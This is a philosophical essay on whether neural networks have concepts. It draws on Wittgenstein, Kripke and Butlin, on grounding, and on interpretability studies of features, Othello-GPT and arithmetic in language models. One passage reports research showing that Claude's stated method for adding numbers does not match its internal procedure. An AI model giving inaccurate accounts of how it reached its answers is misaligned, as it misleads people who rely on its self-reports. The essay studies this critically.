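Dreyfus often cited Wittgenstein as an ally, and they agree that having a rule is not enough to apply it. Wittgenstein argued that someone who has the formula for a number series still has to continue it in one way rather than another, and Dreyfus similarly argued that someone who has all the facts about baseball still has to see which of them matter on a given day. Both deny that a further rule could settle these questions, and both point to what people have learned to do in a shared practice.

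Dreyfus and Wittgenstein use this point to answer different questions. Dreyfus asks what a being must be like to find the right things relevant, and his answer mentions bodies, needs and upbringing. Wittgenstein, in the remarks on the pupil, asks what we go by when we say that someone understands. His answer is mainly how the pupil applies what he has learned, in the circumstances where we teach such things. Similarly, a spectator at a swimming pool can tell who is able to swim without knowing anything about lungs or muscles, and a physiologist's explanation of how people stay afloat would not tell the spectator what to look for.

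The two accounts can therefore both be true, and a machine could challenge one without challenging the other in the same way. Suppose a machine with no body applied the word "gift" as we do for years, including to new kinds of gift. If Dreyfus meant that only a being with a body like ours could do this, he would have been wrong. Wittgenstein made no such prediction, but he would still ask about the circumstances, such as whether the machine has any part in giving and receiving. He would be asking when we are justified in calling its performance understanding, and explaining how the machine came to perform so well cannot answer that.

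## Understanding as having the right internal representations

Many cognitive scientists would side with the physiologist. On their view, whether someone understands a concept depends on which internal states lead her to apply it and on what those states are for. Applying the concept correctly is evidence that she has the right states, but her understanding consists in having them.

### What a state is for

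Smoke carries information about fire because where there is smoke, there is usually fire. When a stage machine produces smoke without fire, the smoke is not an error. But a smoke alarm is for detecting fires, so when burnt toast sets it off, we call it a false alarm.

Functional accounts of representation apply this idea to states inside a person or a machine. A state represents skin if its function is to carry information about skin. It may get that function from a designer, from natural selection or from training, which keeps states that help a system succeed. These accounts allow for error because a state can fail to perform its function, as when a state for detecting skin responds to a leather sofa. The difficulty that quus raised for Millikan's approach also applies to them.

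The philosopher Patrick Butlin uses an account of this kind to ask which machines could share our concepts. He imagines a medical chatbot that asks people about their symptoms and recommends what to do. By far the most likely way for it to do this well is to build a record of the patient that includes, for example, a red patch of skin on her calf. If the record is accurate, the advice will tend to be good. The states that make up the record therefore have the function of carrying information about the patient's skin, even though the chatbot receives only text.

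GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained only to predict the next word, and Butlin argues that this task required information only about words. GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test without any helpful context. For instance, it might correctly give Richard I as the king of England immediately before John. But Butlin thinks this could be because it represents that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common, rather than that John succeeded Richard. He prefers this explanation partly because he would expect GPT-3 to repeat common misconceptions. That is weak evidence, since people repeat misconceptions too, and their false beliefs are still about the world rather than about words.

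Butlin's main reason is his view that only a thing's functions, the purposes that shaped it, determine what its states represent. People can use GPT-3 to answer questions about history, but that doesn't make it GPT-3's function, just as opening tins of paint isn't the function of screwdrivers, though people use them for it.

### Recombining concepts

A system could represent skin without having the concept of skin. Butlin adds the philosopher Gareth Evans's generality constraint as a requirement. If a thinker can think that $a$ is $F$ and that $b$ is $G$, she must also be able to think that $a$ is $G$ and that $b$ is $F$. Someone who can think that her skin is red and that a plant is green can also think that her skin is green and that the plant is red, however unlikely either may be.

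The philosopher Elisabeth Camp points out that a creature could meet this requirement weakly or strongly. An animal might represent a fruit as blue only when it sees a blue fruit, and it might be unable to do anything useful with that representation. A stronger ability would let it form new combinations without being prompted by its surroundings. Butlin thinks a good medical chatbot would need something like the stronger ability. When a patient mentions a rash, the chatbot has to consider that she might have shingles, even though she hasn't said so, and choose a question that would help it find out.

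The chatbot has never had a rash or a headache, but Butlin doesn't think this prevents it from sharing our concepts. Butlin mentions Zion Clark, an athlete born without legs, who can certainly understand a sentence about someone kicking a penalty. The man who thinks arthritis can occur in his muscles shares his doctor's concept because he would accept her correction, and a chatbot could do the same. Suppose it has learned that a tattoo is an ink mark on the skin, and it calls a drawing in marker pen a tattoo. If the patient corrects it and it changes how it uses the word, it defers to other speakers as the man with arthritis does.

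### How training might connect a model to the world

Developers now make chatbots by training language models further, so Butlin's two kinds of system have become two stages in the history of one network. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that such a history can connect the network's states to the world. They begin with the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated with a learner who knows no Chinese and has only a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads her only to more characters she can't read. A network trained on text seems to be in the same position, except that it works with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of characters.

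The learner lacks what Coelho Mollo and Millière call referential grounding, a connection between the characters and the things they stand for. In a later summary of their paper, they give two conditions for it. A state must carry information, directly or indirectly, about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system.

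They think text can meet the condition about information for much the same reason that Durt thinks it carries context. The information arrives indirectly, but most of us learned about quarks indirectly too. Further training can meet the condition about selection. If developers train a model to give accurate answers, its success depends on how things are, and the training preserves states that carry the information it needs to answer correctly.

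This argument works best when somebody checks the answers against the facts. Human raters often can't do this, so they reward answers that look right to them. Such training may select for information about what raters will believe. Their beliefs match the facts about strawberries, but not the facts that most people get wrong. A single model could therefore have states about the world on some subjects and about people's opinions on others.

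Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that text prediction alone is sometimes enough. A network that learns to continue the records of a board game may learn to represent the state of the board, because this helps it predict the next move. If that is right, Butlin was too quick to infer from GPT-3's task that it had information only about words. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that adding a camera is not necessary, and that it is not sufficient either, because a network that receives pictures may represent only patterns of pixels unless its training selected for information about what the pictures show.

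Wojciech Kryszak, who commented on the summary, objected that engineers also tune ordinary industrial controllers until they work. A controller that keeps an oven at a steady heat would then meet both conditions. The controller may represent temperature, but it lacks the concept, because it can't combine temperature with anything else to form thoughts such as "yesterday was hotter than today". So any account of concepts that starts from functions has to rely heavily on Evans's requirement.

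Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly decline to say whether language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. One answer is that it removes an obstacle, because a model could hardly have the concept of skin if none of its states were about skin. It is also disputed whether Coelho Mollo and Millière have removed that obstacle. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but thinks the grounding problem remains unsolved.

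### Features and how researchers find them

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, do claim that language models have forms of understanding, and they support the claim with research on what happens inside them. They take understanding to consist in grasping connections, and they distinguish three levels by what the model connects:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of the same thing, such as the many ways of describing one bridge.
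- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts in line with the facts, such as Marie Curie with being a physicist.
- **Principled understanding** connects many facts through one procedure that yields them all. Their main example is a small network trained on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face.

Conceptual understanding depends on what researchers call features. When a network processes a text, the units in each layer produce a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point $\mathbf{x}$ in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. According to a widely used hypothesis, a feature is a direction $\mathbf{d}$ in that space. The further the point lies in that direction, as measured by

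$$\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{d} = x_1d_1 + x_2d_2 + \dots + x_nd_n,$$

the more strongly the feature is active. Descriptions of cats, for example, would lie far along a direction for furriness and another for pointed ears.

Researchers can't find features by examining one unit at a time, since a network seems to have many more features than units. It can fit them in by representing them as directions that are nearly at right angles, so each unit contributes to many features. This causes only a little interference, because few features matter to any given text.

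To separate them, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It has to reconstruct $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum

$$\mathbf{x} \approx f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_m\mathbf{d}_m,$$

where $m$ is much larger than the number of units in the layer. Training penalises it unless nearly all the strengths $f_i$ are at or close to zero, so it has to describe each text with a handful of directions. The researchers then collect the texts on which one direction is most active, look for what they have in common and give the feature a name.

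### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic used this method on their language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found millions of features. One was active when text in any of several languages named the Golden Gate Bridge or described it as the coloured bridge in San Francisco, and also when the model was given photographs of it. To check whether the feature represented bridges or famous landmarks in general, the researchers looked at what else activated it. Other bridges and other sights in San Francisco sometimes activated it weakly, but only the Golden Gate Bridge produced the strongest activity.

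A feature can be active whenever the bridge comes up without affecting what the model says about it. To test whether this one did, the researchers fixed its strength at ten times its normal maximum. Claude normally said that it was an artificial intelligence with no physical form, but when asked about its physical form after this change, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its beautiful orange colour and its towers. It also kept bringing the conversation back to the bridge, whatever the topic.

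Beckmann and Queloz describe this as a misapplication, because Claude applied the term "Golden Gate Bridge" to itself and it is not a bridge. They mention the case because a concept, unlike the diarist's "S", has to allow for applications that seem right but are wrong. On one view, a system meets this requirement if other people can assess its applications, as they clearly can here. On the functional view, training gave the feature the function of representing the bridge, so it is an error when the feature is active for something else. Beckmann and Queloz think language models plausibly meet the requirement on both views.

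The experiment is good evidence that the feature affects what the model says, but it is an odd example of a mistake. If a surgeon stimulated a patient's brain and she reported a flash of light, we would attribute the report to the electrode, not to poor eyesight. A better example would be a photograph of some other red suspension bridge that strongly activated the feature without anyone amplifying it. Even then, the functional account would only imply that the state was in error. Ginsborg and Brandom would want to know whether the model could treat it as an error, which amplifying a feature doesn't test.

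### A board that the network never saw

Beckmann and Queloz's best evidence for their second level is Othello-GPT, a small network of the kind that Coelho Mollo and Millière had in mind. Researchers trained it to continue written records of Othello games, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. A move in Othello can turn over many of the opponent's discs, so the list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on which square. Yet the network almost always produced legal moves, even in games that began with one opening the researchers had left out of its training. Those games make up about a quarter of all possible games.

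They then trained other networks, called probes, to predict the state of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity alone. The best probes were wrong 1.7% of the time. When the researchers changed that activity to represent a disc as the other colour, Othello-GPT produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. This is more informative than making a model talk about a bridge, because changing one disc also correctly changed which other squares the model treated as legal moves.

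The network seemed to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game. The researchers who noticed this suggested that simple rules of thumb became easier for it to use once few moves remained. Beckmann and Queloz think large models are similar mixtures of memorised passages, shortcuts and general procedures, which all affect the same answer at once. In one study of logical arguments, a model contained a mechanism that processed their form correctly, but other mechanisms overrode it when the premises sounded absurd. People take shortcuts too, though Beckmann and Queloz think we are better at noticing and overruling them. They conclude that we can't tell from a model's broad success which kind of mechanism produced it.

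### Deciding what a feature represents

Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, explains why it is uncertain which concept a feature represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. One method for image classifiers, network dissection, compares the part of a picture that most activates a unit with parts that people have already labelled. If a unit responds to the part showing an aeroplane, the method labels the unit "aeroplane", but the unit may be responding to a tube with wings, which the same part also shows. If the right concept is missing from the researchers' list, the method still assigns the best match on it. Researchers see only some of the things that activate a unit, and these are compatible with more than one concept.

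Letting researchers choose their own examples only partly helps. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, imagines researchers collecting pictures of basketballs to find where a network represents them. If nothing else in the collection is orange, they may instead find where the network represents orange. Räz recommends using several methods on the same network and trusting a result more when they agree. This is sensible, though methods that start from the same pictures could all give the same wrong result.

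Freiesleben proposes two tests for whether part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the network receives instances of the concept, and removing or altering the part must remove or change the concept's effect on the network's predictions. He finds that the units identified by network dissection do badly on both tests. Even in the best published examples, the area that activated a unit and the area that people had labelled overlapped by at most 30%, and the researchers counted anything above 4% as a match. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". Removing units reduced performance on the relevant class by only about 8% on average.

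These results count against single units, but the Golden Gate Bridge feature is a direction involving many units. It also does better on Freiesleben's tests, since it responds quite specifically to the bridge and altering it changed the model's answers. But removing the feature would be more informative than amplifying it. If Claude could still answer questions about the bridge without the feature, that would show that the model doesn't normally rely on it, even though the feature can make the model talk about the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that researchers still disagree about sparse autoencoders, which sometimes find features that don't hold up on new texts or that are artefacts of the statistics.

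Boge (2024) suggests in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* that networks have something less than concepts. A functional concept proxy gives a network the abilities that a concept gives a person, but in some circumstances it fails in ways that show it was only a substitute. To find out whether the bridge feature is a concept or a proxy, we would have to test it on further cases, as Wittgenstein's teacher has to do with her pupil.

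### Whether a mechanism can be a criterion

A follower of Wittgenstein can use this to object that correct application is still the criterion of understanding and the mechanism is at most a symptom. The researchers named the feature by looking at what activated it and judging, from their own grasp of the concept, that these were cases of the Golden Gate Bridge, much as a teacher judges whether a pupil has applied a word correctly.

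But a symptom can become a criterion, as Wittgenstein noted in paragraph 79 of *Philosophical Investigations*. Doctors once recognised tuberculosis by coughing and wasting. They now go by the bacterium, and a patient who has the cough without the bacterium has some other disease. Perhaps researchers will likewise come to treat a system's internal mechanisms as the criterion for understanding. Whether they should do so depends on what we would say about two systems that behave alike but work differently.

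*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) discusses a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers might fit the rule that cats have pointed ears and the rule that cats have slit pupils equally well. Two networks that each relied on a different one of these features could agree on every picture so far, but they would classify a cat with folded ears differently. This is not a problem for Wittgenstein, because he never thought that a short run of correct answers was enough for understanding. Looking inside the networks only helps us find sooner a picture on which they would disagree.

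Another of Budding's examples provides a harder pair. Researchers found where a language model stored the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and changed the location to Berlin. The model's answers then also placed the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower, a detail the researchers had not added. Budding takes cases like this as preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge, meaning that some structure in the model guides its answers as a rule would, though nobody wrote the rule down. A second system could give all the same answers about the tower before the change but store each one separately. Changing one of its entries would alter one answer and leave the tower in Paris in all the others.

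This difference can show in how the systems behave. If we told both that the tower had moved to Berlin, the first could correct its directions, but the second would keep sending people past the Seine. Wittgenstein's teacher also judges a pupil by how he responds to correction, so she could tell the two systems apart. To make the second system behave like the first here too, its programmers would have to store a reply for every correction anyone might make, which would turn it into something like Block's machine.

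If they managed it, the two views would finally conflict. Someone who judges only by applications would have to say that both systems know where the tower is, or find a difference in their circumstances. On the representational view, only the first system has a state whose function is to carry that information. The representational view seems more plausible here, for the same reason that EQUATION seems to understand falling better than an enlarged LOOK-UP. Wittgenstein's remarks leave some room for the representational view, since he allowed that the connection of wires could settle when a player piano began to read. His account of the pupil was about creatures whose workings the teacher couldn't see.

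The Wittgensteinian is still right that nobody could have identified the first system's state as being about the Eiffel Tower without looking at the answers it affects. But once researchers have identified such a state, they can learn how the system produces its answers, which the answers alone do not show. A hundred correct answers give little reason to trust the next one if each comes from a separate entry, but much more reason if they all come from one state that the system also uses for new questions.

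## What networks that add have learned

Addition is a good test of whether a network has learned a general procedure or many separate answers, because nobody disputes the answer to a sum, whereas people may disagree about whether a network has misapplied the concept of a game. Researchers can generate as many new sums as they like and have a computer mark every answer. They can also train a network on sums alone, so they know exactly which ones were in its training data.

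### Addition on a clock face

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. This works like addition on a clock whose hours are numbered 0 to 112. The count returns to 0 after 112, so 68 + 57 gives 12 instead of 125. The researchers trained the network on about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers (30%) and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary label, so nothing in the input indicated that 57 comes after 56.

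The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues then worked out the network's procedure from its weights. It is easier to follow on an ordinary clock with 12 hours, where the sum 9 + 5 should give 2:

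1. Turn each number into an angle. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes $A = 270°$ and 5 becomes $B = 150°$. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are 0 and −1 for 9, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 5.
2. Combine these into the cosine and sine of the two angles added together:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B = 0.5$$
$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B = 0.87$$

   These belong to an angle of 60 degrees, which is the position of 2.

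3. Score every possible answer by $\cos(A+B-C)$, where $C$ is the angle of that answer. The score is 1 for 2, 0.87 for 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, which is directly opposite.
4. Give the answer with the highest score.

On a clock with 113 hours, neighbouring numbers are so close that the right answer would score 1 and the next number 0.998. The network avoids this problem by using five circles at once. The step from one number to the next is 14/113 of a full turn on one circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. If the circles count equally, the score of an answer $c$ to the sum $a + b$ is

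$$\sum_{k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k (a+b-c)}{113}\right).$$

For 68 + 57 modulo 113, the answer 12 scores 1 on each of the five circles, for a total of 5. The answer 13 scores 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, for a total of about −2.

To check this account, the researchers removed parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five circles made its answers considerably worse, while removing everything else made them slightly better. It is therefore unlikely that the researchers had just imagined the circles when they studied the weights. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes the same use of trigonometry in an image-generating network that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

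The researchers also followed how the procedure developed. For roughly the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums. From then until about pass 9,400, the circles gradually replaced the memorised answers, changing the network from something like LOOK-UP into something like EQUATION. Its performance on both the training sums and the new ones hardly changed during this period. Accuracy on new sums rose only afterwards, when the remains of the memorised answers disappeared.

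Memorising and rotating both give the right answer to every training sum, so the sums did not determine which procedure the network would learn. Weight decay, a part of the training method that keeps shrinking the weights, favoured rotation because the circles need smaller weights than the memorised answers do. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the network never generalised. Weight decay has the same role here as the parrot's nature in Ginsborg's example.

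### Partial rules in language models

A language model isn't trained only to add, and its method can be much less tidy. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four models: two versions of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave a model a sum, replaced the activity of one component with its activity during a different sum, and measured how much the answer changed. In the smaller Llama model, the components identified this way accounted for 96% of its performance on the arithmetic they tested. In the later layers, about 200 units per layer, roughly 1.5% of the units there, were enough.

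Most of these units follow simple partial rules. When the model calculates 226 − 68, for example, one unit is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes answers in that range more likely. If another unit favoured results ending in 8, the two together would favour 158, 168 and 178, and other units could make one of those the most likely. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither memorise sums nor use a single general algorithm. They matched 91% of the most important units to such a rule. These descriptions are approximate, because the researchers counted a match when the sums that activated a unit overlapped by more than 60% with the sums the rule covered.

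A rule about results between 150 and 180 applies to thousands of subtractions, including many that never appeared in training. The collection of rules can therefore generalise without containing a recognisable method of subtraction. It also appeared early in training and gradually approached its final form, without a late change of procedure like the one in the small network. But Nikankin and colleagues studied only numbers that the model reads as a single token, which for the smaller Llama model means numbers up to 1,000. Longer numbers take several tokens, and the model may process them differently.

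Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a similar mixture in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, one path through the network estimates the size of the sum while another determines its last digit. If the estimate is between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. But when asked how it got 95, Claude describes the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, but had to learn to do them "in its head" without such help. Anthropic also warns that its method captures only a fraction of what happens in the model, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact.

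On this evidence, Claude's explanation of how it reached 95 is wrong, though it does justify the answer. A person who adds 36 and 60 and then subtracts 1 could also show that 95 is right by carrying, and that wouldn't make us doubt that she can add. But Claude's explanation does show that we can't find out which procedure a model uses by asking it.

### Sums longer than the training examples

An estimate and the last digit are enough to determine a two-digit sum, but they would leave most of the middle digits of a 20-digit sum undetermined. Longer numbers are therefore a natural test of what a model has learned. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) use this test in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. They compare a model's training examples to the finite history of someone's use of "plus" in Kripke's argument, a history that fits both addition and quus.

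The researchers trained several existing language models further, each on 50,000 sums of numbers up to a fixed length, and then tested them on longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy at trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
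| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column labels | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

Llama-3.2-1B got nearly all 15-digit additions right and nearly all 16-digit additions wrong, whereas a pupil who can add 15-digit numbers on paper would find 16-digit numbers only slightly harder. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such sudden drops to how networks encode token positions, which works badly at distances that did not occur in training.

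The last row of the table supports this explanation. For that version of Qwen3-0.6B, Barman and colleagues added labels marking each digit's column. The labels contain no information about carrying, yet the network generalized much further beyond its training examples. So differently designed networks generalized differently from the same kind of examples, as also happened when Nanda and colleagues removed weight decay.

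Barman and colleagues also looked for the last digit of the sum in the internal activity of Llama-3.2-1B. After ordinary training on sums, a probe could recover the digit only 12.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. After training that supplied extra information about the numbers, the probe recovered it 84.8% of the time, but accuracy still collapsed on longer sums. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that these tests don't fully separate the ability to represent long numbers from the ability to add them.

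*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) describes a network trained on five-digit numbers to write commands telling a calculator to add them. It did this perfectly for five-digit numbers but hardly ever succeeded with longer ones. The calculator did all the adding, so the network must have failed at writing out the longer numbers. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) reports that a small network may already have every rule it needs for adding digits, yet fail when the same numbers appear in a different layout.

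### Telling the model the rule

A model might do better if it did not have to discover the rule. Barman and colleagues gave models a procedure for column addition and asked them to record every step. At each step, the model had to add the last digits and the carry, put the resulting digit in front of the answer so far, then apply the same procedure to the numbers without their last digits. They call this a test of recursion because each step uses the result of the one before. They used models whose weights are public and turned off the mode in which the Qwen models write out lengthy reasoning before answering.

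Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to 0%. Only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the procedure. When it added 55,900 and 40,560, its record had a 0 for every digit of the answer, which would have led to 100,000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96,460. It nearly always removed the last digits correctly, but its carries were right only 49.4% of the time, about as often as if it had always written the same carry.

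The steps that Qwen3-32B wrote down in that example can't have produced its correct answer, so something else did, as with Claude's explanation. Yet for numbers of 20 digits or more, Qwen3-32B did better with this prompt than when asked only for the answer. With the answer-only prompt, it was right 26% of the time at 35 digits. So writing out the steps may have helped even when most of them were wrong.

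Barman and colleagues tested abstraction with 214 pairs of word problems. In one pair, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The researchers name these quantities $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and the model must produce the formula $(a-b-c)d$. It must then apply its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps back 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each, for a total of $3,485.

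Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored almost the same when they solved the second problems directly, at 91.6% and 90.2%. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%, a gap that didn't show up in their results on ordinary problems. When the researchers made the numbers much larger, up to 13 digits, Qwen3-32B's score fell to 43.5% and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, even though the Llama model still produced the right formula for more than 85% of the original problems.

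This fall probably reflects difficulty with calculation more than with abstraction. When Qwen3-32B was given the same large numbers, already matched to their variables, and solved the problems directly, it scored 45.3%, hardly better than with its own formula. Many of the problems also involve multiplication, which becomes difficult much sooner than addition as numbers grow. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that the strongest models it tested got more than half of eight-digit multiplications right, but every model failed at 15 digits.

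### Commercial models with and without tools

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. For every model that worked without tools, accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better, because it usually calculated the sum with a short program. It still made mistakes when it didn't run a program or miscopied the result. The developers have since replaced these models, and newer ones may score differently.

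Two kinds of mistake account for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first, the model lines the numbers up wrongly, as if one had moved a few places to the side. In the second, it carries a 1 when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when a column adds up to 10. GPT-5's score was also affected by something unrelated to addition. It takes in digits in groups of three, and it did noticeably better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, so that no shorter group was left over at the end.

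Bie and colleagues found that they could often describe the carrying mistakes as independent slips. If a sum has $n$ columns where such a slip is possible, and the model slips on each with probability $p$, it gets them all right with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

About a fifth of columns are of this kind, so a 20-digit sum has about 4 and a 75-digit sum about 15. If $p$, the chance of an error in each of these columns, is 2%, the model gets the shorter sum right 92% of the time and the longer one 74% of the time. Accuracy falls as sums get longer, even though the model does the same thing in every column.

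### What a fall in accuracy shows

*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that a child who understands addition does not occasionally calculate that 2 + 2 = 5, so a model that makes such errors is "completely failing to understand addition". It also argues that a system that has learned to add 16-digit numbers truly understands addition only if it can add million-digit numbers too. Nobody could reliably add million-digit numbers by hand, and few people can add even two 20-digit numbers in their heads, but we don't conclude that they lack the concept of a sum.

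People do much better with paper. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) describes a hypothetical man who can only add single digits and carry, but who can do large calculations by repeating these steps and writing down the results. We would usually let someone use paper before deciding that he couldn't add. A language model can use its own text in the same way, but when Barman and colleagues let models do this, the models' accuracy still fell. So limited working memory is a good excuse for people's mistakes, but it doesn't fully excuse the models' mistakes.

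Kripke's argument doesn't predict that a network will fail on longer sums, although Barman and colleagues write that a model that has learned only regularities of its training examples will collapse on them "as the plus/quus problem predicts". Kripke's sceptic asks what makes an answer correct, and he could ask that of a mathematician who never makes a mistake. If a network got every sum right up to a thousand digits, the sceptic could name a function that differs from addition only on longer sums. If it failed at 21 digits, that wouldn't show that it had meant quus, because the sceptic denies that there is any fact about what it meant. Failure therefore can't support the sceptic, and Barman and colleagues accept that success on a finite set of sums can't answer him.

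Test scores do provide evidence about which procedure a network uses, and how accuracy falls with length matters more than the fact that it falls. Suppose a model got 2.7% of digits wrong, regardless of length. It would get about 87% of five-digit sums right and 38% of 35-digit sums, which is close to Qwen3-32B's results with the supplied rule. Two figures can't establish that this is the explanation, but they show that a large decline can be compatible with one procedure that the model carries out imperfectly at every length. A constant error rate per digit can't explain the results of Llama-3.2-1B, which got 94.4% of sums right at the trained lengths and 0.1% just beyond them, so something in that network stops working at the boundary.

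The network with the calculator shows that something other than the addition can stop working. The researchers trained the improved version of Qwen3-0.6B with column labels, so it may have learned a different procedure from the original. Its improvement therefore does not show that the original had learned to add and was only losing track of the columns. To find out what the original had learned, the researchers would have to remove its difficulty with columns without retraining it, then see whether it carried correctly.

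Repeated attempts can also show the difference between what a model can do and what it usually does. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), a small model called R1-1.5B answered only 8% of three-digit sums in base 7 correctly at the first attempt, but 98% within 32 attempts. Its first attempts suggest that it can hardly add in base 7, yet it often finds the right answer if it keeps trying, though someone has to pick that answer out from the others. A teacher would probably want more than one success in 32 attempts, and Wittgenstein wouldn't have accepted a pupil who got the series right once in a hundred.

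### What a known procedure adds

Knowing the procedure gives us reason to expect right answers to sums that nobody has tried, and can also help us predict wrong ones. If Claude used only an estimate and a last digit, we could predict that it would fail at long sums, even if it had answered every two-digit sum correctly. In the small network, the circles explain why it correctly answers sums outside the training set. They also show that it can't do ordinary addition, because it has no position for 113 and starts again from 0.

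The small network's task has so few possible sums that Nanda and colleagues could test every one. A function that matched the network's answers on all of them could not differ from it on some untested sum, because none would be left. This removes a difficulty that arises with people, who can be tested on only some of the sums they could be asked.

But Kripke's question about correctness remains. For 68 + 57 the network gives 12, which is right because the researchers wanted addition modulo 113. If another team had wanted ordinary addition and ended up with exactly the same weights, 12 would be a mistake. Kripke made this point about malfunctioning machines. It applies here even though we have a complete list of the network's answers and a good account of how it reaches them, because both would be the same for the two teams' networks.

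## What wrong applications show about the concept behind the right ones

Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph of a red Christmas bauble "strawberry". It may have the concept of a strawberry and have misapplied it. Or it may have a different concept, one that covers small, shiny red things, and have applied that concept correctly. The photographs it got right don't help us decide, because ripe strawberries are small, shiny and red.

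Cases that fall under only one of the two concepts are more useful. Some strawberries are white when ripe, and many sweets are red. If the network rejects the white strawberries and accepts the sweets, even in clear photographs, colour and shine determine its answers. If it goes wrong mainly when the picture is blurred or leaves hide half the fruit, its mistakes are like those of a person who knows what a strawberry is. The most informative test is to change one feature, keep the rest the same and check whether the label changes.

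Errors that track an irrelevant feature are systematic, like those of Wittgenstein's pupil who swapped neighbouring digits. But people also make systematic mistakes with concepts they have. For example, a man may think arthritis can occur in the muscles but would accept his doctor's correction. So the pattern of a system's errors can show which features it responds to, but to show that it has a different concept, we would also need to know how it responds to correction. An image classifier provides little evidence of this kind, since the only way to correct it is to train it further.

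### Hospitals and textures

Researchers call a feature a "shortcut" if it predicts the right answer in the training cases but isn't what the concept is about. One example is the word "not", which BERT relied on. In a more famous story, a network detected the weather instead of tanks, but that network never existed.

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York were labeled "pneumonia", compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. The networks could identify almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from, apparently with help from the metal markers that technicians place near the edge. A network trained on both collections could therefore score well by rating every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia. It did noticeably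 worse on X-rays from a third hospital system.

The hospital is real evidence. A doctor who had to guess what an X-ray showed without seeing it should ask where it was taken. But she wouldn't say she had learned anything about the patient's lungs, which she needs to know about to treat the patient. Nothing in the training required the network to distinguish the two kinds of evidence, since both helped it predict the label.

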